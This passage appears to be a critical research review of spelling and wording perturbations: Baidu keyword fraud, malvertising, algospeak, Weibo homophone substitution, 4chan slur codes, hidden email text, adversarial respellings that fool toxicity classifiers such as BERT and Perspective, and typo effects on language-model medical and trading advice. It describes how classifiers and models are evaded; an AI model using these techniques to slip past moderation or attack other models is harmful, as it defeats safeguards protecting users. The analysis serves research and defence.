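The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors work for Baidu, which has an interest in a good result. But the explanation is straightforward, since the fraud depends on the page appearing in the results and Baidu was removing the pages. It is much less clear how many people the detector saved from fraud altogether, because a fraudster could tell the next victim to use another search engine.

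The findings also suggest that studies relying on blacklists, such as Joslin's, could miss almost all of this fraud. VirusTotal, which combines many security companies' verdicts, flagged only 0.89% of the domains as malicious, and only 0.17% appeared on the public lists that the researchers checked.

### Whether victims lost $631,328 a day

Liu and colleagues estimate that Baidu's users may have lost up to $631,328 a day. The calculation has three parts:

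218 million daily users × 1 victim per million users × $2,896 per victim = $631,328

The first number comes from published statistics, which cover only the period up to the end of 2021. The second is an assumption, and the paper gives no evidence for it. The third is the average loss in the 20 of the latest 100 complaints that mentioned an amount.

The average depends heavily on one loss. The 20 losses ranged from $100 to $33,443 and averaged $2,896, which adds up to $57,920, so the largest accounts for about 58% of the total. Without it, the average would be $1,288, and the same calculation would give about $281,000 a day.

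The assumed rate implies 218 victims a day. Baidu received about 111 complaints a day in the worst week and 55 a day on average before the detector started. If everyone who complained had lost money, 218 victims a day would mean that a quarter of victims complained to Baidu in an average week and half in the worst one. That seems high, since many people would complain to the police, the game company or nobody at all, so there could have been more than 218 victims a day.

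However, many of the people who complained may not have lost anything. If the 20 in 100 who gave an amount were the only ones who lost money, the complaints represent about 11 losses a day, or roughly $32,000 at $2,896 each. The published estimate would then be right only if about one victim in 20 complained to Baidu. This is possible, but the study didn't measure it.

The complaint counts are also harder to trust because the researchers say they sampled 2,000 cases from a single week of complaints in August 2023, but the highest weekly count they report is 777. Some complaints may have listed several pages, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

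Baidu's logs allow a rough check. They recorded about 30,000 visits a day to the fraudulent domains from its search results, so 218 victims a day would mean one for every 138 visits. That isn't implausible for a fraud in which someone has already talked the visitor into going to the site. But one victim may visit many times, and some visits may come from the fraudsters or automated programs. The evidence supports losses of tens of thousands of dollars a day before the detector started, though the $631,328 figure is a guess that could be several times too high or too low.

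### The same trick on Google and Bing

To test whether other search engines were open to this fraud, Liu and colleagues invented the English word "Navigrake", made a page for it and submitted the page to Google, Bing and two Chinese engines, 360 Search and Sogou. The page became the first and only result for the word on all four. This is unsurprising, because a search engine should return the only page that contains a word. The experiment shows how little a fraudster has to do, but it didn't test whether the engines would have detected a fraudulent page, because the one submitted was harmless.

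The researchers also searched the other engines for 500 of the invented names from Baidu. They found none of them, but the engines' suggested searches led to 653 new names. They think fraudsters use different names for each engine. Another possible reason is that most of the original sites were already gone, since only 3.35% of the pages were still active in April 2024.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the 653 came from Google or Bing. The fraud evidently existed outside Baidu, but this test doesn't show how common it was on any one engine. The suggestions are worrying in themselves because they can show an invented name to people the fraudster never contacted. The researchers reported their findings to the companies.

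Their tests covered ordinary search results, but a cautious player might now ask a chatbot whether ZuNuYou is safe. As with the altered drug name, the chatbot might repeat the claims of the only page it found. Or it could warn the player that no independent source mentions the platform, which would be more useful than a list of links.

### Misspelled brand names in advertisements

An advertisement can put a fraudulent page at the top of the results even when the searcher spells everything correctly. In January 2025, *Google Needs to Strengthen Ad Security After Latest Malvertising Incident* (Brinkmann, 2025) described an attack on users of Homebrew, a popular program for installing software on Macs. The attackers registered a slight misspelling of Homebrew's web address and bought a Google ad for their copy of the site. The ad could display the real address, so even a careful reader would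 have seen the misspelling only after clicking.

Here, the misspelling was in the web address, so correcting the spelling of the search query couldn't have helped. The attack depended on getting past Google's checks of its advertisers and on the visitor not looking at the address bar.

Similar ads continued in 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious Google Ads target crypto users with wallet drainers*, which relays a warning from Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group. In March, the group saw a clear increase in Google ads that imitated cryptocurrency brands, and it blocked more than 356 malicious ad links within a few weeks. The ads sent visitors to copycat sites built to empty their accounts. The report doesn't include a count of the ads that used a misspelled name.

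BforeAI's *Tales of Advertising Abuse* gives a better idea of how likely a searcher is to see a malicious link than the number of blocked links does. The company, which sells protection against this kind of fraud, searched Google in the United States every day in September and October 2024 for 605 brands, adding words such as "login" or "pricing". It collected nearly 33,000 ads and classed 0.3% of them, or about 100, as malicious. The searches used the brands' own names, so they don't show whether misspelled names attract more fraudulent ads.

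The 0.3% can't be compared directly with Joslin's 1.19% either, because the first is a share of ads and the second is a share of search terms with at least one malicious link among ten results. If most of Joslin's affected pages had only one malicious link, about 0.12% of the links were malicious. Fraudsters also succeed with ordinary search terms. Paudel and Stringhini (2026) built a system called LOKI that predicts which searches will return many fraudulent shops, so that investigators can find the shops before customers report them.

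People who type a web address directly have no spelling corrector. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on a study finding that the vast majority of parked domains now redirect visitors to scams or malicious software. These domains have no real website and are mostly expired addresses or misspellings of popular ones. The result can depend on the visitor's device. In October 2025, an address resembling that of the FBI's internet crime reporting site showed a harmless holding page in one test but sent a phone user to deceptive content. An investigator who checks such an address only from an office computer could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

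## Deliberate respelling on social platforms and in spam

Buyers and sellers on Baidu respelled banned search terms so they could still find each other. People on social platforms do the same with hashtags and captions. Most use no software and learn what works by noticing which posts disappear.

### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

In February 2012, press reports criticised social networks for hosting communities that treat anorexia and bulimia as ways of life instead of illnesses. By May, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest had announced plans to limit this content. Instagram blocked searches for some of the communities' tags and put a warning in front of others.

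Users responded by changing the spelling. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The tag in their title respells "thigh gap", a space between the thighs that these communities admire as a sign of thinness. They found that variants of the moderated tags became more complex over time. Groups that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for disordered eating. Posts with the variant tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

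The study can't establish the claim in the university's headline that banning words makes the problem worse. It didn't compare these groups with a similar community that Instagram left alone, so nobody knows how they would have changed without the ban. The least committed members may have left when the familiar tags stopped working. The people who remained would then have been more active and more unwell on average, even if the ban had made nobody worse. The study also didn't count the people who searched for a plain tag, found nothing and gave up, and they are the people a ban is most likely to help.

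Respelling may have served a purpose besides evasion. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) studied over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. Spelling variation became more frequent, and the variants moved further from the original word. In the paper's title, for example, the second tag is one edit from "anorexia" and the third is two. Newcomers used the most extreme spellings, and those who did tended to stay active longer. Users who only wanted to avoid a block could have stopped at the first spelling that worked, so the odd spellings probably became a sign of membership too.

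The Georgia Tech team suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to help organizations first. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. The researchers hadn't tested either idea.

### Sound-alike words on Weibo

Users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, tried to evade political censors by replacing words with others that sound alike. This works well in Chinese because many characters share a sound. For example, "harmonize" is slang for "censor" and sounds almost the same as "river crab", so users wrote "river crab" when they complained about censorship.

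A censor can add "river crab" to the list of blocked words. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) tries to prevent this by having a program choose the replacements. For each character in a blocked word, the program finds others with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combines them, scores each combination by how common its characters are, and picks one of the top 20 at random. The random choice keeps any single replacement from becoming well known, and because the characters are common, a censor who blocks a replacement will also block ordinary posts.

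The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and guessed which words had triggered the censorship, mainly by looking for words that were much more common in censored posts than in others. They then published each post twice from new accounts, once as written and once with those words replaced by sound-alikes, and checked every minute for 48 hours whether each version was still visible.

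| | Original wording | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
| Lost in other ways, apparently with a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

About 59% of published posts were still visible after two days, whether or not they used sound-alikes.

The paper's best-known result is that altered posts lasted three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.9 hours compared with 1.3. But these averages cover only the posts in the third row, so the 1.3-hour figure is based on only 31 posts. Most of the original posts that vanished did so in other ways and are left out. Weibo also blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts, and the result could have been quite different if it had chosen other accounts.

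Whether altered posts were more likely to be published than the originals is also uncertain. The paper's table implies that Weibo failed to publish 32 altered posts, but the text gives 46. The difference from the 56 unpublished originals is statistically significant if the number is 32, but not if it is 46.

More than half of the original posts survived, though Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that censors paid less attention to new accounts without followers, or no longer cared about old news. The results might be very different for posts about a current protest from a well-known account. The experiment is also more than ten years old, and Weibo's filters may have changed since.

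### Whether readers understood, and what censors would pay

The researchers showed the altered posts to 22 Chinese speakers on Mechanical Turk, and three people read each post. Readers reported difficulty in only 2.9% of cases, and for 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers understood the text. However, they could name all the original words only 30% of the time, and at least half of them 60% of the time. They evidently got the general meaning from the rest of the post. The researchers had also told them that some words were replaced, which someone scrolling through Weibo would have to notice unaided, but the writer's followers would know more about the topic than these readers did.

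To estimate the cost to censors, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted how often the replacements occurred by chance in 11.7 million ordinary posts. The average was 5,510 posts for each blocked word. They scaled this up to Weibo's 100 million posts a day and assumed that a censor can read 50 posts a minute:

5,510 ÷ 11.7 million × 100 million ≈ 47,000 posts a day

47,000 ÷ 50 ≈ 940 minutes, or nearly 16 hours

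For all 422 blocked words in the study, that comes to about 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of the total. Reading them would take roughly 830 people working eight-hour shifts.

The true number could be higher or lower. The 5,510 is an average for one replacement, and a censor would have to watch for all 20, but adding up the figures for each replacement would count a post several times if it contained several of them. The estimate also assumes that only a person can tell whether a sound-alike is used innocently. A current language model could probably sort many of these posts by context, at much lower cost than in 2015.

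### Coded words on TikTok

TikTok users call their version of this "algospeak". They write "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian", and use "unalive" for both "suicide" and "kill".

In June 2022, three researchers listed 70 such terms, searched TikTok for videos that used them and contacted 198 of the creators. They interviewed the 19 who agreed. Each had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. Fifteen lived in the United States and the rest in Britain or Canada. Several made videos about sex education or gay and transgender life, and others posted comedy, book reviews or business advice.

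Most of the creators said TikTok had punished them for harmless videos because it ignored context. A woman who made videos about sexual assault said TikTok had flagged one for harassment because she had written the word "harassment" in it. A sex educator said TikTok had removed a diagram of a vulva but left explicit videos up. Another creator said a video on LGBTQ+ issues had reached other users only on the eleventh attempt, after the creator used many coded words. Some whispered sensitive words in case TikTok was checking the audio, and some wrote "fake body" on videos of lightly dressed people so that TikTok wouldn't treat them as nudity.

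The creators believed the coded words helped, but only for a while. One estimated that they worked 90% of the time. Several thought TikTok had learned to detect the popular ones, and that a new word such as "unalive" lasted longer than a respelling such as "s3x". *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found that the codes help creators avoid penalties but often make it harder to produce good videos.

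Interviews can show why people use these words, but they are much weaker evidence of how TikTok's filter works. The creators rarely knew why a video had failed. If someone posts a video with "sex" that gets few views, then one with "seggs" that does well, the second may just have been a better video. The researchers also found their participants through coded videos that were still online, so they could not have included anyone whose coded videos had all disappeared. One participant talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others felt they needed a code. A TikTok spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that users' fears were misplaced, since many popular videos discuss topics related to sex.

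The creators' suspicions have some basis, though. TikTok had previously restricted the visibility of posts by LGBTQ+, disabled and obese users who had broken no rules. TikTok's search also recognized some codes. Three of the researchers' 70 search terms, including "sewer slide" for "suicide", brought up a helpline or a reminder of the rules instead of videos. This does not show that TikTok's moderation system treated videos containing those terms the same way.

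To test the claims properly, researchers could adapt the Weibo experiment. They would use many similar accounts to post pairs of videos that differ in only one word, then compare removals and views.

News organizations have had similar trouble. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* that TikTok sometimes flags its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks within words. It avoids substitutes such as "corn" for "porn" because the broadcaster works in 32 languages, and people outside a group or culture may not understand them. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store* describes the practice as now changing journalism.

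A code has a drawback for the speaker even when it gets past the filter. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed by Yates (2024) in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". People may adopt it whether or not the filter would have stopped them. *Dodging the algorithm*, a column in the student newspaper The DePaulia, says many users have become more careful since American investors took control of TikTok on 22 January 2026. This is an impression, not based on a count of posts from before and after.

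Respelling can therefore protect dangerous posts, political speech and harmless posts that a filter has misjudged. If TikTok converted every coded word back to its normal spelling before checking a video, it would catch more posts that encourage self-harm. But the sex educator's videos would also be easier to remove, unless TikTok first fixed the mistakes that led her to use codes.

### Company names as slurs

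In September 2016, users of the message board 4chan started a campaign known as Operation Google. News had just come out about Conversation AI, the Jigsaw project that led to Perspective. The users agreed to replace racial and religious slurs with well-known company and product names, so that "Google" stood for Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Bing" for Asian people. They reasoned that Google would have to censor its own name or let the abuse through.

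Using an ordinary word as a slur is a word-level attack that makes blocking the word impractical. Suppose 10,000 posts a day contain the word "Google" and 20 of them use it as a slur. A filter that blocks the word removes those 20 posts and 9,980 harmless ones. Blocking a respelled slur such as "mor0n" removes few harmless posts, because almost nobody writes it for any other reason.

The campaign could also lead classifiers to misjudge harmless uses of the words. If many of the posts that people label as abusive for a classifier's training contain "Skype", the classifier may learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. An ordinary complaint about a dropped Skype call would then get a higher toxicity score. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to compare a classifier's scores for ordinary sentences before and after it was trained on such posts.

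Perspective didn't launch until February 2017, so the spread of the code in 2016 isn't evidence that it beat the filter. A classifier that uses the whole sentence also has a good chance of detecting something odd, because people rarely talk about deporting a search engine. Another drawback for the code's users is that readers who don't know it may miss the insult, whereas they can read a respelled slur at once. But once enough people know what the word means, a target can recognize the abuse and still struggle to get a moderator to act on it.

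### How people's respellings differ from a program's

People invent more varied respellings than attack programs do. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 human-written respellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, and comments by Wikipedia editors and news site readers. People repeat letters ("dirrrty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), swap in letters with the same sound ("republikan"), and capitalize a hidden word ("democRATs").

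To find these, the researchers built ANTHRO, a program based on Soundex, an old method of filing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same, and can keep more than the first letter. It groups words with the same code, then uses edit distance to discard those whose spelling is too different.

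The researchers then checked how many of each attack program's respellings of offensive words also appeared in real comments. For Reddit, they used five offensive words and counted a respelling only if at least 50 people had written it. For news comments, they used over 3,000 words and 34 million comments.

| Program | Seen on Reddit | Seen in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
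| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER, which adds accents to letters | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO was bound to do well because it copies respellings from the same kinds of websites. The other programs' results are more informative, because people use few of the respellings they generate. TextBugger imitates typing errors, yet only about one in 14 of its respellings appeared in the news comments. A laboratory test with such a program can show that a classifier is fragile, but a moderator will never see most of the test words.

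Crowdworkers and professional annotators also compared pairs of toxic comments, one altered by ANTHRO and the other by TextBugger. They found that ANTHRO's human spellings kept the meaning better and looked more like a person's writing. For instance, ANTHRO might change "dumb" to "dummb", where TextBugger wrote "dub". The comparison used only comments on which both programs had fooled BERT.

With filters in place to undo accents and look-alike characters, TextBugger and ANTHRO each fooled BERT and RoBERTa classifiers about 81% of the time on average. When the researchers added a spelling corrector, TextBugger's rate fell to 66% and ANTHRO's to 74%. The corrector had been trained on lists of common misspellings and on random edits, which resemble TextBugger's changes more than ANTHRO's spellings, such as "pooorly" and "de-pres-sion".

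As with typing errors, random respellings did much less harm than chosen ones. When Le and colleagues randomly respelled up to half of each of 200 toxic comments, Perspective's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.82. It dropped to 0.12 when a program picked whatever worked best and could also use TextBugger's respellings. The paper calls this score precision, but since all the comments were toxic, it was presumably the share that Perspective still recognized as toxic. People without such a program can do better than random respelling by copying spellings that have survived moderation, as the Instagram and TikTok communities did.

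A collection of respellings doesn't show how many were meant to fool a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a searchable database of human respellings, deliberately counts them whether or not they change any system's output. Many people who wrote "democRATs", for example, were probably insulting Democrats rather than trying to evade a filter.

### Hidden text in email

Spammers can go further than people on social platforms, because an email can contain text that its reader never sees. An email is often a small web page, with instructions for how each part should look. The sender can use these instructions to hide letters, words or whole paragraphs from the recipient, while the spam filter still reads them.

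Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, calls this "hidden text salting" and has seen senders use it in several ways. Hidden characters inside a company's name can stop a filter from detecting that the email claims to come from that company. Hidden text can also cause software to misidentify an email's language, so the filter may apply the wrong rules. Some senders also use hidden text to disguise harmful code in attachments.

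Breaking up a brand name works like a misspelling, but padding adds words to outweigh the ones already there. The toy classifier for film reviews gave "clever plot, dreadful acting" a score of −0.5 and labelled it negative. If the writer adds a second, hidden "clever", worth +1.5, the score rises to +1.0 and the label changes, though the visible text stays the same. A spammer can shift a filter's score in the same way by adding a paragraph of harmless text.

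Each extra change makes a post on Instagram or Weibo harder to read, but hidden padding doesn't affect readability, so the sender can add as much as the filter will accept.

Cisco Talos reported in January 2025 that it was seeing more of these emails, and The Hacker News' *CSS to Evade Spam Filters* (2025) dates the increase to the second half of 2024. The same styling instructions can also let a sender track what recipients do with an email. Cisco Talos' follow-up later in 2025, *Too salty to handle*, described the use of hidden text in malicious email as widespread. The group had found it in the body, headers, attachments and preheader, the line of preview text that an inbox shows beside the subject.

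Legitimate senders hide text too, such as a newsletter preview line that doesn't appear in the opened email. But Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate email, which makes it a useful warning sign. Whether a filter can block on that sign alone depends on how much legitimate email it receives. Suppose 30% of spam and 3% of legitimate email contain hidden text, and a company receives 1,000 spam messages and 9,000 legitimate ones. Blocking every email with hidden text would stop 300 spam messages and 270 legitimate ones.

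Cisco sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it also sees a lot of real mail. Its reports are good evidence that spammers use hidden text but weaker evidence that it works, because the researchers can study only the emails they recognized. An increase in those emails could mean that spammers are using hidden text more, that Cisco has become better at spotting it, or both. To measure how much hidden text helps, someone would have to send the same test emails with and without it through the same filters and count how many of each arrived.

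## Errors followed through to medical, financial and police decisions

When a spam filter wrongly lets a message through, nobody loses anything until a person acts on the message. Few researchers have followed errors toward that point, and most of those who have stopped at medical advice or a simulated trade, without involving real patients or investors.

### Patient messages with typing errors

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to answer patients' messages, then altered the messages in ways that shouldn't affect treatment. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is built for medicine. The researchers used 61 cancer cases from OncQA, a collection written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out cases where the patient's gender would affect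 treatment.

A simple program made five of the nine altered versions. It inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the positions in the text, added spaces or line breaks at 1.5%, changed everything to capitals or lower case, or turned full stops into exclamation marks. The smaller Llama model made the other four by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by rewriting the message in an uncertain or a more emotional ("colorful") tone.

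Each model wrote free-form advice. The smaller Llama then extracted yes or no answers on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other resource.

Because answers vary from run to run, the researchers subtracted the rate at which answers changed when they sent the same message again. For example, if the self-care answer changed in 10% of cases when the message was repeated and in 17% when it was misspelled, they would report 7 percentage points. The table shows these differences for the self-care question, averaged over the models and both collections.

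| Change to the message | Answer changed either way | Switched to self-care | Switched to self-care wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
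| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The paper's summary reports a shift of about 7–9% in self-care recommendations. That figure counts changes in both directions, so it does not mean that 7–9% more patients were told to stay at home. The paper puts the average shift towards self-care at about 4.6 points, though the nine figures in its table average 3.8.

Typing errors made the advice less consistent, but they had the smallest effect of all on switches to self-care. The 1.0-point effect has a margin of error of 2.6, so it could easily be zero. There are two small signs of harm. Wrong switches to self-care rose by 1.8 points (margin of error 1.6), and models withdrew a recommendation to see a clinician 1.9 points more often (margin 1.7). The researchers could identify wrong switches only where they had a clinician's answer for comparison, in 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.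 The models' overall accuracy on these cases did not change.

The messages contained more typing errors than most patients would make. In the paper's example, four of the 30 words in a message about a rash contain an error, such as "feWw" and "somekthing". *Ensuring Safety and Trust* cites spelling error rates of up to 7% in health records, about half the rate in that example. The errors were also random, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests, random errors did more damage than realistic ones.

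### Spaces, gender and diagnosis

Women fared worse than men after most of the changes. Models were more likely to stop recommending that a woman see a clinician, and more likely to do so wrongly. On the self-care question, men's answers sometimes changed more often, but women were more likely to be wrongly advised to care for themselves. The largest gap the researchers single out came from adding extra spaces, which led the models to make about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

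That result needs checking because the paper's example of extra spaces also inserts the word "male" twice, though the patient is a woman. It begins "I've dev male eloped a rash". The example with the gender removed has a similar fault and lists the same woman as male. These mistakes may be only in the printed examples. But if they were also in the data, the test of spaces was partly a test of gender, and the published figures don't show how much of the 7% came from formatting.

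Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases drawn mostly from medical exam questions. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the model read a written case and by 6.5 to 7.5 points when it got the information through a simulated conversation or a summary of one. Every other change had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points. Oddly, converting the text to lowercase did as much damage as misspelling it. This may be because something else differed between the original and altered runs, so these figures are weak evidence about spelling in particular.

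The researchers also repeated the treatment test with the models' randomness set to zero, so that any change in the advice could only come from the altered text. They report that 24% of recommendations changed. However, the table lists 24% for the unaltered messages too, and 24.8% for those with typing errors. The effect of the errors was therefore either very large or less than one percentage point, depending on which part of the paper is right.

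*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) isolates the effect of spelling more cleanly, though in a tool that looks up medical trial results rather than one that advises patients. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 5.9 points. Lower case, brand names or abbreviations changed it by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. The errors were all in a word the search depended on, much like those in the misspelled queries that disrupted vector-based rankers.

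### Clinicians given the same altered cases

No clinician in *The Medium is the Message* read an altered message, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have been misled too. Two follow-ups by some of the same researchers made that comparison, but neither included typing errors.

For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the three treatment questions about 800 texts. Three students judged each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students recommended self-care more often than the models, by a margin of about 37%, and disagreed with each other more than the models did.

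The researchers conclude that changes of gender and tone affected models more than people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. But this measure can make a very consistent model look unstable. A model that never recommends self-care has a mutual information of zero, although its answer never changes, and the models in the study almost never recommended it. The students were affected by summaries, recommending self-care over 30% more often when they read one written by GPT-4 instead of the original case.

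In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with physicians instead of students. The ten physicians had an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o agreed with their majority decision on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient wrote in a more emotional tone.

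A change of tone can alter the medical content, since a frightened patient may sound sicker, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over gender and tone changes, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for MedGemma, 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.0 for Qwen2.5, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. The physicians' result partly reflects how the cases were selected, but the selection doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 lost about ten times as much as MedGemma.

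The altered messages also led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but mostly more care than the patient needed in the 2026 study. The studies used different models, and the first extracted its answers from free-text advice. Gourabathina and colleagues had said they meant the 2025 results to show that advice changes, not that it will reliably change in one direction. There is now good evidence that some models' advice is unstable when a message's tone changes. The evidence on how spelling affects treatment advice still comes mainly from one experiment, which found a small effect in models that companies have since replaced.

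### One changed word in a tweet about a company

Some investors use software that reads social media to predict share prices. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three such models, which combined past prices with tweets to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 companies from 2014 to 2016.

An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, but can quote one and change a word in the copy. The model then reads both. In the paper's example, a tweet about the mining company BHP said that details of a plan were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the prediction from up to down. (A human reader would probably take the copy for a mistake, since "exercised" isn't a synonym for "filled" here.)

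The white-box attack chooses which tweet to copy, which word to replace and which near-synonym to use, calculating from the model itself how each choice would affect the prediction. The researchers tried two ways of searching for the best choices and compared them with random choices. The table gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong when the attack used one copied tweet with one replaced word.

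| Model | Random choices | First search method | Second search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are far below those for attacks on film reviews, because the model also reads the genuine tweets and the prices. The attack worked much better when the researchers replaced the original tweet instead of adding a copy. The table has no row for reposting a tweet unchanged, so some of the effect of adding a copy may come from the repetition rather than the new word.

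To measure the effect in money, Xie and colleagues simulated an investor with $10,000. Each day the investor divided the money equally among the shares that the model predicted would rise, and sold them the next day. After about two years of trading, the investor had $3,200 less with the attack than without it. The paper gives this difference as "75%-43%" without explaining the two numbers. If they are the portfolio's final value as a share of the starting money, the strategy lost a quarter of the money even without the attack.

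A real trader could only lose money this way if their software accepted tweets from unknown accounts, including near-copies of ones it had already processed, and bought shares based on the model's prediction without anyone checking. The attacker would need a copy of the model, or a close stand-in, as well as the tweets and prices it was about to process. They would also have to repeat the attack day after day without the trader noticing. The attack would harm the trader by making them buy a share that falls or miss one that rises.

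The attacker would also have to know which predictions to attack. Xie and colleagues measured success only on correct predictions, but nobody knows which predictions are correct until the next day. Suppose a model is right on 60 days out of 100, which the paper describes as about the best available. If the attack reverses 15% of the correct predictions and leaves the others alone, the model is right on 51 days. If it reverses 15% of all predictions, it spoils nine correct ones but fixes six wrong ones, so the model is right on 57 days. If the simulation also attacked only correct predictions, the $3,200 is probably too high.

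Inventing news would be easier than replacing a word. Xie and colleagues mention that in 2013 a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, after which shares briefly lost $136 billion in value. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested invented news on a language-model trading agent in a simulator with 15 real companies' shares, and the attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average. Neither case depended on spelling or synonyms. *TradeTrap* (2025) notes that research on attacks in finance is limited and has rarely covered complete trading systems.

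### The arrest over a greeting

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. A police spokeswoman confirmed to The Times of Israel that officers had held him on suspicion of incitement and released him when they found the mistake (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). Gizmodo reported that he was free after several hours.

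The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), an AFP story published by The Express Tribune, says police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. The translation may not have been the only reason for the arrest. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* says the bulldozer particularly worried the officers because attackers had used such vehicles before.

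If Haaretz was right, the police treated a machine translation as evidence without having a colleague check it, which would have taken seconds. An attacker who could cause such a mistranslation would benefit from the same lack of checking.

But the case provides very little evidence about perturbations. Nobody has suggested that the man misspelled his greeting or that anyone altered it. Haaretz attributed the error to Facebook converting the Arabic into a string of Latin letters that isn't a real Arabic word but looks a little like the verb "to hurt". The linguistics blog Language Log found this account puzzling in *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Testing whether spelling played any part would have required running several spellings of the caption through the same version of Facebook's translator, and the reports don't mention such a test.

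### Tracing a loss to a spelling

Suppose a patient misspells a symptom, a chatbot tells them to stay at home, and they become seriously ill. To test whether the misspelling affected the advice, an investigator would need the exact characters the chatbot received, because a screenshot or retyped copy can lose a look-alike or invisible character. They would also need the same version of the model, with the same instructions and earlier conversation. They would then have to send the message many times as written and many times with only the spelling corrected.

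Even a clear difference between the two spellings might not show that the misspelling caused the advice a particular patient received. A chatbot might recommend staying at home in 20 of 100 runs with the correct spelling and in 22 of 100 with the misspelling. The misspelling raises the risk, but the correct spelling would have produced about 20 of those 22 answers anyway. If a patient was told to stay at home, the misspelling probably wasn't the cause. If the numbers were 2 and 80, it almost certainly was. The shifts that Gourabathina and colleagues found for typing errors are much closer to the first case.

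The investigator would then have to show that the patient relied on the advice, and that seeing a doctor sooner would have prevented the harm. In a financial case, the investigator would have to show which tweets the software had processed when it placed the order, what it would have bought without the altered tweet, and how much that purchase would have earned.

Hardly anyone can do all this. The patient sees one answer and has no reason to try another spelling. The company that runs the chatbot may have the logs, but it has little incentive to publish them, and it may have replaced the model by the time anyone complains. A hospital or trading firm that investigates will probably record a missed diagnosis or a bad trade, but not the typing error several steps earlier. Victims of the nonsense-keyword fraud on Baidu complained directly to the search engine, yet researchers still had to assume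 a figure for how many people had lost money.

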